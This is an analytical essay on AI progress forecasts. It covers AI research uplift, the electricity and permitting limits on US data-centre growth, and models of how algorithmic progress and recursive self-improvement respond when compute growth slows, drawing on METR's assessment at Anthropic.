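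These results weaken the most dramatic forecast made with TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as quickly as the ability to choose experiments, which nobody has shown.

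### More work and faster progress

A company can do much more research work without making progress much faster, because the work still left to people limits the pace. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, each project would take 74% as long, and research would be 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps people with the work they lead, so the true effect could be larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes such a limit at Anthropic, where people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

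OpenAI and Anthropic distinguish between activity and overall progress. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity. In August, Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Estimates differ widely on how much extra labour it would take to double the pace. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast, and thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which would be about fortyfold if that uplift was fourfold, as the company seemed to claim. The right figure depends largely on how often researchers are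 waiting for chips instead of for ideas or code.

### Why this matters for chips and population

According to Bloom and colleagues' figures, the chip industry has to double its research effort about every ten years to keep improving at the same rate, and it cannot keep finding twice as many engineers. But the number of AI systems that can do research at once grows with the hardware, doubling in ten months if the world's computing power grows 2.3-fold a year. Extra researchers help less when people have to test ideas in a chip factory, where an experiment can take months however many researchers are available.

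AI can also get more out of existing chips. At the 49% yearly improvement that Epoch AI measured, price-performance takes about two years to rise 2.3-fold. A model with Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage over the best expert would therefore give the same benefit as about two years of better chips. This applies only to experiments like those in TasteVal, and would not make the final training run cheaper.

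AI matters to the population argument because it means the number of researchers need not depend only on the number of people. Jones's equation applies equally well if some researchers are machines. Suppose AI did 26% of the research in every field while people did as much as they do now. Total research effort would be 35% higher, enough to make up for 60 years of a 0.5% yearly decline in human researchers. This is only an illustration, since few fields are as easy to automate as AI research, but it shows that AI could postpone the problem for a long time without completely replacing scientists.

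People would still matter wherever AI could not do an essential part of the work. If AI still cannot choose good problems, a shrinking population would eventually slow discovery, though each scientist could direct many more projects than today. Hanson's pause would happen only if transformative AI were far away and AI research assistants improved very little in the meantime, and such limited improvement already looks unlikely.

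### Paying more for compute

Finally, optimists argue that companies can afford more expensive compute if it does more valuable work. In TasteVal, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary and computing. If chips and AI services became ten times as expensive, the model's attempt would cost $2,820, still less than a third of what the expert cost before the increase. Where AI can replace such costly work, a large rise in computing prices need not reduce demand for compute.

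Epoch AI calculates that GDP could rise by 7–10% if AI doubled output on half of all remote tasks. The hardware for the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, less than 1% of US GDP. Better models could therefore repay investments on that scale.

Much of the gain may never reach the companies that pay for the chips, because competition can pass it on to customers through lower prices and customers may not want the most capable model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, cited a *Financial Times* report in August that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. Epoch AI's You and Bye would have expected revenue growth to slow as the industry matured, and found its acceleration in 2026 "simply astonishing". They suggest the acceleration may be temporary, since coding agents had just become good enough for widespread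 use and ChatGPT's launch had produced a similar jump.

Revenue has clearly paid for more compute, but revenue per chip has not risen so far, despite much better models. If chips stopped getting cheaper, companies could keep expanding as long as each chip still earned more than it cost. If chips became much more expensive, each would have to earn more than it does now.

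## Whether enough power and sites can be found for data centres

A company with the money and chips for a data centre still needs a site with electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build. A grid connection, a large transformer, a gas turbine or a new power line can each take longer, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) lists all four as bottlenecks in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). A developer can speed up its own construction, but a utility has to study how a customer that uses as much power as a city will affect its other customers, and then order equipment from a few manufacturers. Some finished buildings therefore stand empty. Semafor's *US data centers sit dark as electrification lags* (2025) mentions one in Nvidia's home town that had waited six years for power.

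The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. At full power, the centre would use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $53 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. A year's delay therefore costs as much as more than nine years of electricity, so companies will pay far more than the normal price for power that is available now.

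### How much electricity AI needs

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7% of the world's total of 28,600 TWh (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026). The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the total. The world can generate that much, but supplying it is difficult because data centres cluster in a few places and their developers want power within two or three years.

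Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% a year. This would slow the growth of the world's AI computing power, which has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If chips do 30% more calculation per unit of energy each year, 25% more electricity allows compute to grow only 1.6-fold. The true figure is probably higher, because compute grew much more in 2025 than 50% more electricity and a 30% efficiency gain can explain. Lower-precision arithmetic may account for some of the difference, and so may chips that companies had bought but not yet switched on. If efficiency improves 1.7-fold a year, compute can grow 2.1-fold.

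The IEA's projected increase of 465 TWh may be too low. It is equivalent to 53 gigawatts (GW) running day and night, but data centres rarely use their full capacity, so it might mean 90 to 130 GW of new capacity over five years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites, expects more than 50 GW to be added worldwide in 2027 alone. Its report *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts another 62 GW in the United States in 2028. The IEA and SemiAnalysis can both be right only if many of the new data centres fill up slowly. Some do, because operators install servers in stages and often ask for larger connections than they need at first. The IEA's projection for 2030 has also barely changed since 2025, and growth in 2025 was in line with it, whereas most of SemiAnalysis's 62 GW is in projects where construction has not started.

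### What the United States has and plans

Estimates of US capacity differ widely. The Chinese business publication Huxiu collected most of those below in *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), on what would happen to AI if the United States could not build data centres. Bloom Energy's figure comes from Semafor's *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds* (2026), and Aterio's from *22,5 GW kapaciteta data centara stiže uprkos moratorijumima* (2026), a Serbian news report.

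| Stage | Estimates of US data-centre capacity |
|---|---|
| In use | 60 GW (Newmark), 80 GW in 2025 (Bloom Energy) |
| Under construction | 57 GW (Cleanview), 80 GW (Wood Mackenzie), 87 GW (Aterio), 90 GW (DCMap) |
| Planned but not started | 228 GW (DCMap) |
| Total pipeline | Over 430 GW (Wood Mackenzie) |

These figures cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work. Projects counted as "under construction" are also at very different stages. Of Aterio's 87 GW, only about 50 GW had reached the stage of putting up a building, and 22.5 GW was at least three-quarters finished.

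Figures for planned capacity are much less reliable. ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, has requests from large users for about 474 GW, roughly five times its peak demand. Most of these requests are speculative, filed to hold a place in the queue. BNEF, an energy research firm, expects the United States to have 195 GW of data centres in 2035, so most of what developers now plan would not be built by then. Even this forecast may be too high, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*, because BNEF relies on past completion rates and most new projects come from developers who have never built a data centre.

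### Delays so far

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that more than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open in 2025 were late, though the research firm Sightline had found only nine cancelled projects. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) made the stronger claim that up to half of the year's new capacity could be late. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) had already traced a version of this claim to a Bloomberg article about Chinese electrical parts, which other outlets had restated in stronger terms. It recommends checking the filings for every project, which is slower but more convincing. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may arrive in the near term, but this is less alarming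 than it sounds because so many plans are speculative.

Gas turbines and data-centre space show clearer signs of scarcity. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, faster than factories can expand. In the main US markets, only 1.4% of rentable data-centre space was empty in the first half of 2026 despite record construction, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*.

Existing power stations can meet some of the extra demand from data centres. Rhodium Group modelled higher data-centre demand and found that the country would build about as much new generating capacity by 2030 as in the baseline, because so little more can be ready in time. Existing gas and coal plants would run for more hours instead. Data centres would still get their electricity, but pollution would rise and prices probably would too.

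### Bans and pauses

Local governments in the United States imposed 173 moratoria on data centres in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) puts the total at more than 300. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and in 40 of them they favoured restrictions or went against developers.

These bans have stopped very little so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes a SemiAnalysis audit of about 21 GW of projects in areas with moratoria. Three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, were likely to be late. Most bans did not cover the site, did not affect the permit the developer needed, or came at the wrong time to delay the project. However, the audit left out the permit pause in Texas and covered projects that were already well advanced.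 It also could not count developers who will now avoid those areas.

State bans could do more harm. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first on 14 July, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). It stops state environmental permits for new data centres that can use 50 MW or more. Hochul expects it to last about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) says it has no fixed deadline and runs until the state finishes an environmental study. Nearly 12 GW of data-centre requests were waiting for grid connections in New York, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*, but SemiAnalysis thinks the order has delayed less than 1 GW.

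Texas matters more, with 88 GW of planned capacity. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and paused approvals to power up large new ones. In September he also told the state environmental agency to stop issuing them permits. He lost the November election, and the agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January and has promised to halt new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. New laws would normally take effect in September 2027, so a second pause could last much longer than the first. She has since tried to reassure businesses, and it is unclear how strict she will be.

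Other states have mostly promised or debated restrictions. The incoming governor of Georgia campaigned for a statewide pause. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* lists 12 states where the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for one. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a national ban in Congress. The bill has little chance of passing, and Gaster (2026) argues in *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won’t Overwhelm the Electricity Grid* that it is unnecessary.

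Cancellations are also rising. Huxiu cites a count of at least 21 large US projects cancelled between July and early November, nearly as many as the 23 in all of 2025. Local opposition was the main reason for 33 of the 69 cancellations since 2024. For comparison, Davis and Olson map 720 sites that companies are planning or building.

A single refusal can hold up a huge project. In New Mexico, officials blocked the gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion site for OpenAI. Oracle, which is developing the site, issued a force majeure notice to limit what it would owe if the project was late or never opened. OpenAI's finance chief nevertheless said after the midterm elections that the company would continue its expansion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026).

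### Ways round the grid

Many US developers plan to burn gas on site, though only about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A site without a grid connection needs spare turbines for breakdowns and sudden changes in demand, so the IEA calculates that it must install 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses. At $2,000 a kilowatt, a rough price for a new gas plant, the generating capacity for a 1 GW data centre would cost $2.6–3.4 billion. That is 10–14% of the roughly $25 billion Nesov estimated for a leading training system in 2026. The shortage of turbines is a bigger obstacle than their price, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is reliably faster than waiting for the grid. Developers can avoid the queue for large turbines by using many small ones.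 SpaceX plans to install 35 turbines of about 21 MW each at its Texas data centre, for a total of 750 MW.

Solar power with batteries avoids the need for turbines but takes a lot of land. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a steady 1 GW requires at least 4 GW of panels, plus about 16 GWh of batteries for the hours without enough sun. The panels would cover roughly 100 square kilometres, and the system would cost about $7 billion at $1 a watt for panels and $200 a kilowatt-hour for batteries. It would still need backup for cloudy weeks. Data centres already use batteries to smooth the power drawn by AI servers, which can change by more than half within a second. S&P Global (2026) reports large batteries at xAI's Colossus sites and at Abilene, and the IEA expects 20–25 GW of battery storage at data centres by 2030.

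The cheapest way to find more power may be for data centres to use less when demand on the grid peaks. Grids have to meet demand on the hottest and coldest days, so they have capacity to spare for most of the year. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could supply another 76 GW if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25% over the year, equivalent to about 22 hours of full use. If a year of operation is worth $500 million to a 100-megawatt data centre, losing 0.25% of it costs just over $1 million, which a developer should gladly accept to open a year earlier. Training runs can be paused, but services with paying customers are harder to interrupt, and the estimate leaves out local bottlenecks in power lines.

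Companies can also build abroad. SemiAnalysis expects data centre capacity to grow by 38 GW in the United States and by more than 50 GW worldwide in 2027, so other countries would provide about a quarter of the growth. Those countries also have queues and local opposition. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Google has halted work on two sites in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review. Within the United States, developers are looking at federal land, and DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* counts 17 proposals for campuses there.

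More efficient chips can do more computing with the same power connection. Huxiu reports a test in which Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation when running one particular model. That gain is far larger than the roughly 30% yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of basic arithmetic. But the test favours the new system's strengths, and the gain for training will probably be much smaller. Most customers will not have the system until 2027.

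Data centres in orbit would have nearly constant sunlight and no neighbours to object to them. If the satellites weigh 20 kilograms for every kilowatt they use, a 1 GW centre would weigh 20,000 tonnes, several times what the world's rockets carried into orbit in 2025. At $1,500 a kilogram, launching it would cost $30 billion, more than the chips themselves. At $200 a kilogram, which Google has suggested is possible by the mid-2030s, the launch would cost $4 billion, comparable to the cost of on-site gas power. Orbital data centres are therefore very unlikely to relieve a shortage before 2030, though they might help later.

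### If no unstarted project were built

Huxiu's article considers an extreme case in which the United States freezes every data centre not yet under construction. It assumes that those already under construction are finished on time, chips remain available, and companies do not move the work abroad. Adding the 57–90 GW under construction to the 60 GW in use gives a ceiling of about 120 to 150 GW around 2028, or 2 to 2.5 times today's capacity.

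The article then compares the growth of effective compute with and without the freeze. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, and it assumes algorithms improve threefold:

without a freeze: 4 to 5 × 3 = 12 to 15 times a year

with a freeze: 2 × 3 = 6 times a year

The 2 is meant to be the improvement in chips' energy efficiency. The article gets it by comparing the growth in training compute with the growth in the power used for training, which was 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. But training compute also depends on how long a run lasts:

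training compute = power × length of the run × operations per unit of energy

Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, so efficiency accounts for only about a 1.4-fold gain (2 ÷ 1.4), close to the 30% measured for chips. Since runs cannot get much longer, a complete freeze in power would leave effective compute growing about fourfold a year instead of sixfold. A thousandfold increase would then take about five years, compared with 3.9 years at sixfold growth and 2.7 years without a freeze.

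That calculation applies only once training can get no more power, which might be well after 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest run to need 4 to 16 GW in 2030, which is 3–13% of the frozen total. A leading company could rent more of the existing capacity or convert buildings used for other work. It would probably have to split a run between sites, as Google has done with Gemini. Delays in sending data over long distances waste computing power, however. The shortage would first affect ordinary users and smaller companies, through higher prices and tighter quotas.

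The assumption of a nationwide freeze is also far from current policy. The article treats pauses as already covering about 41% of planned capacity and extends them to the rest. But that figure, from Thomas (2026), *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, is the share that new governors could pause. Thomas writes that the elections do not mean the end of the boom. More than half of the 41% is in Texas, which resumed issuing permits a few days after the article appeared. A pause of a year or two would postpone projects, whereas the article's ceiling requires a permanent ban.

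However, assuming that every site under construction will be finished on time overstates future capacity. Builders rarely manage that, and some sites counted as under construction are little more than cleared ground. If only the 50 GW of buildings already going up in Aterio's count were completed, capacity would reach only about 110 GW.

The freeze would also remove less capacity than the article suggests. The article compares the ceiling with a future where developers build every planned project and capacity grows more than fivefold. BNEF projects 195 GW in 2035, so a ceiling of 120–150 GW would remove 45–75 GW, or roughly a quarter to two fifths.

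### Higher prices, then slower growth

Until the end of 2027, power shortages will mainly raise the cost of compute and delay individual projects. Barkin and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due next year in the 20 most important states is already under construction. On-site gas and batteries add perhaps 10–30% to the cost of a large site, which companies can afford because a year's delay would cost them far more.

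From 2028, the need for power and permits is also likely to slow growth, because most of the capacity due then still lacks both. On the more generous assumption about efficiency, the IEA's projection implies that the world's AI compute will roughly double each year. If growth fell to that rate from 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase would take 3.3 years instead of 2.5. A long pause in Texas would slow growth further if other large states copied it. A lack of power would stop growth altogether only if nearly every alternative failed at once and chips stopped becoming more efficient.

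## Whether AI progress slows when compute growth slows

If a lack of money, buildings or electricity slows the growth of compute towards 2030, AI progress could slow by as much, by less or hardly at all. Much depends on how far progress in algorithms also relies on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and concluded that if compute doubles half as often, the length of task AI can complete will also double half as often. Fourfold yearly growth, for example, would become twofold.

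### Why compute counts twice

The model starts from two trends. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the compute that OpenAI used for research and training also grew at a roughly steady exponential rate. Two equations connect them. In the first, the time horizon depends on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

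growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

This is Jones's equation for the growth of knowledge, except that E, the compute available for experiments, replaces the number of researchers. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The long-run result also has the same form:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Compute is growing so fast that algorithms should approach this rate within months. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of compute, the two equations combine into

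growth rate of time horizon = k × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

Here k is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. More compute lengthens the time horizon both by allowing larger training runs and by helping researchers discover better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that k is about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β. With these values, ten times the training compute would lengthen the time horizon 2.8-fold if the algorithms stayed the same. If researchers also ran ten times as many experiments, the better algorithms they found would bring the total increase to 7.7-fold.

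The result holds only if k stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does because the time horizon and compute both grew steadily for years. But research staff and budgets were also growing exponentially and could explain the same pattern. The time horizon has also stopped growing at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found in April 2026 that progress on three of four capability measures, including the time horizon, had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models.

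### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues also estimated k directly from two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same algorithms to train models of several sizes, so differences in ability should come mainly from compute. The estimate used 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. Time horizons for Llama were measured on METR's tasks, though less carefully than usual, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated the rest from benchmark scores.

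They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted one slope to all of them. That slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit. Meta had trained every Llama model on the same text, so the largest models had less text than was ideal for their size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

The fit is good, but it supports the less controversial half of the model, which is that a larger training run predictably lengthens the time horizon when the algorithms stay the same. It does not show whether researchers need more compute to invent new algorithms, because the test holds the algorithms constant. The curve also flattens slightly at the top, and both families date from before reasoning models became common. The same method implies that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval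 runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### Delays under OpenAI's spending plans

To estimate the effect of a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its past rate and that compute would grow after 2030 as fast as in 2029–30. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

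Models would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer because models reach 80% reliability later, so more of the progress happens during the slow period. If growth halved in 2028, for example, a milestone due in 2030 would slip to 2032, and one due in 2034 would slip to 2040.

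These dates depend heavily on the shape of F. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen data, the delay to one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. A slight bend in a curve fitted to 30 points can therefore affect the dates more than the slowdown does. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and OpenAI's spending so far can't test it because the slowdown starts later.

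At first, a company could hide the effects of slower compute growth by giving training runs a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two. Companies have room to do this, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. But it would leave fewer chips for experiments, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly later.

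### Adding researchers

The crucial assumption is that compute limits algorithmic progress and research labour does not. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues relax it by replacing E^λ with a mixture of compute and labour:

growth rate of A = constant × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ ÷ A^β

L is research labour and α is its weight. An estimate of 0.67 for OpenAI makes labour twice as important as compute. With this weight and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute, so labour supplies only about a seventh of all progress despite its larger weight.

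The equation gives very different results with other assumptions about labour. In these examples, compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year:

| What drives better algorithms | Fall in the growth rate of capability |
|---|---|
| Only compute | 50% |
| Compute and labour, with labour growing 1.6-fold a year | 43% |
| Neither, because algorithms improve at a fixed rate | 26% |
| Compute and labour, with labour speeding up to 6.7-fold a year | 0% |

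(The 43% is below Whitfill and colleagues' 45% because they rounded or assumed faster growth in compute.) So if AI does none of the research, the dispute is about whether such a slowdown would cut progress by a quarter or by half. No company could keep hiring fast enough to reach the last row, but the number of automated researchers might grow that quickly.

### Acceleration on a fixed stock of chips

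Whitfill and colleagues rule out by assumption a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. Others think something like this may be close. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that automated research would compress so much progress into one year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade.

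Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this could happen. Whitfill is also one of the economists behind that paper. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress although human labour and training compute stay constant. Better models add to research effort, more research effort improves the algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. The loop sustains itself if

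return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is 1. They estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability, measured by the ECI, by about 0.065 points, or 4.5 points for each doubling. The threshold is therefore a 15% increase in research effort for each extra ECI point, because that increase eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly another point.

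The actual response seems to have been lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with Claude. Spread over 16 points, that gain is a 9% speedup per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They also expect the response to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

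This conclusion could easily reverse. One cited estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research would then be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the measured 9%. The calculation could also be wrong in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is producing less than assumed.

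An acceleration could also be brief or narrow. AI may improve some algorithms very quickly and others hardly at all. If the software that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half the chip's top speed, AI can at most double the software's speed. AI might also become much better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, without becoming much more useful in the rest of the economy. That would shorten forecasts for automated AI research more than forecasts for transformative AI.

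### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment provides the best evidence on whether research can speed up without faster growth in compute. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models.

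The published measurement uses Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the in-house scores may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

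METR is much less sure what caused the acceleration than that it happened. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI now causes about 80% of it, but other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have doubled.

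Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could say where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, which is better than a silent omission, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. In its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic has a further threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the company's fastest earlier pace, with AI as a plausible cause. The company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

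If METR is right, the version of Whitfill and colleagues' equation that leaves out labour can't plausibly explain how much capability progress sped up. Under that version, if training compute kept growing fourfold a year and the pace of progress doubled, compute for experiments would have had to grow about 70-fold in a year. Even if the pace rose only 1.4 times, METR's lower estimate, experiment compute would have had to grow about 12-fold. Anthropic rented a great deal of capacity in 2026, but it needed much of that for customers. Something other than compute must have contributed, most likely AI research labour or a run of unusually productive ideas.

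### How much extra labour it took

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than twice the research labour. Better algorithms account for only part of that progress, so Cotra calculates that they must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, though such reports tend to be too high.

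A tenfold gain from AI over the 20 months since February 2025 amounts to fourfold growth a year. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, research labour would have grown about 6.4-fold a year, close to the rate needed to offset a halving of compute growth. The result is encouraging for optimists, but the argument is partly circular because Cotra derived the tenfold figure from METR's estimate using an equation of the same kind. Labour would also have to keep growing at that pace, which would require the gain from AI to reach a hundredfold by the middle of 2028.

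The same estimate does not meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration on fixed compute. If labour and compute matter equally, ten times the labour gives only 3.2 times the research effort. Spread over at least 16 ECI points, the gain is at most about 7.5% per point, half the 15% threshold. Recent models could be well above this average, but the published data are too sparse to tell.

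### Where a ceiling might be

Davidson thinks METR's result counts against the most extreme view of the bottleneck, on which extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. It does not test the more moderate view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Economists often describe such a cap with the formula

pace of research = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

E and L are compute and labour relative to today. The more negative ρ is, the less one can replace the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with ρ at −0.2, unlimited AI labour would raise the pace of software progress about 30-fold. With the equal weights used here, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32. The table shows how the pace would change if research labour increased while compute stayed the same:

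| Research labour | No ceiling (ρ near 0) | Moderate bottleneck (ρ = −0.2) | Severe bottleneck (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 times | 2.0 times |

A severe bottleneck is hard to reconcile with algorithms improving two to three times as fast. But with ten times the labour, algorithms would improve about 2.8 times as fast under a moderate bottleneck and 3.2 times as fast under none, and METR's estimate is far too rough to distinguish the two. The difference becomes large only when AI does a hundred or a thousand times as much research as people used to.

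In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson gives this less weight, because METR looked only 12 months ahead, was not confident, and had to redact its analysis of several bottlenecks. His caution seems right, because a bottleneck that takes effect at a hundred times today's labour would not be visible now. Finding no bottleneck over the next year is also weak evidence about the years after 2028, when compute growth is most likely to slow.

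### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Some new methods help mainly at large scale. Davidson gives the hypothetical example of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network processes each piece of text. It might make a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but one of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If much of algorithmic progress is like this, a compute slowdown would slow AI progress more than Whitfill and colleagues calculate. Researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, and the methods they had already found would also improve models less.

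Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham's group also describes an extreme case in which capability equals training compute (C) multiplied by the smaller of C and the level of the algorithms (A). In that case, once A exceeds C, better algorithms add nothing until companies can afford larger training runs.

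Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but expects its effect to be small. Estimates of algorithmic progress may include gains that came from larger runs. Suppose a company used 10²⁵ FLOP for its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, it would conclude that algorithms had improved 3.3-fold. A fairer test for a world with fixed compute would use the new algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the true gain was 2.5-fold.

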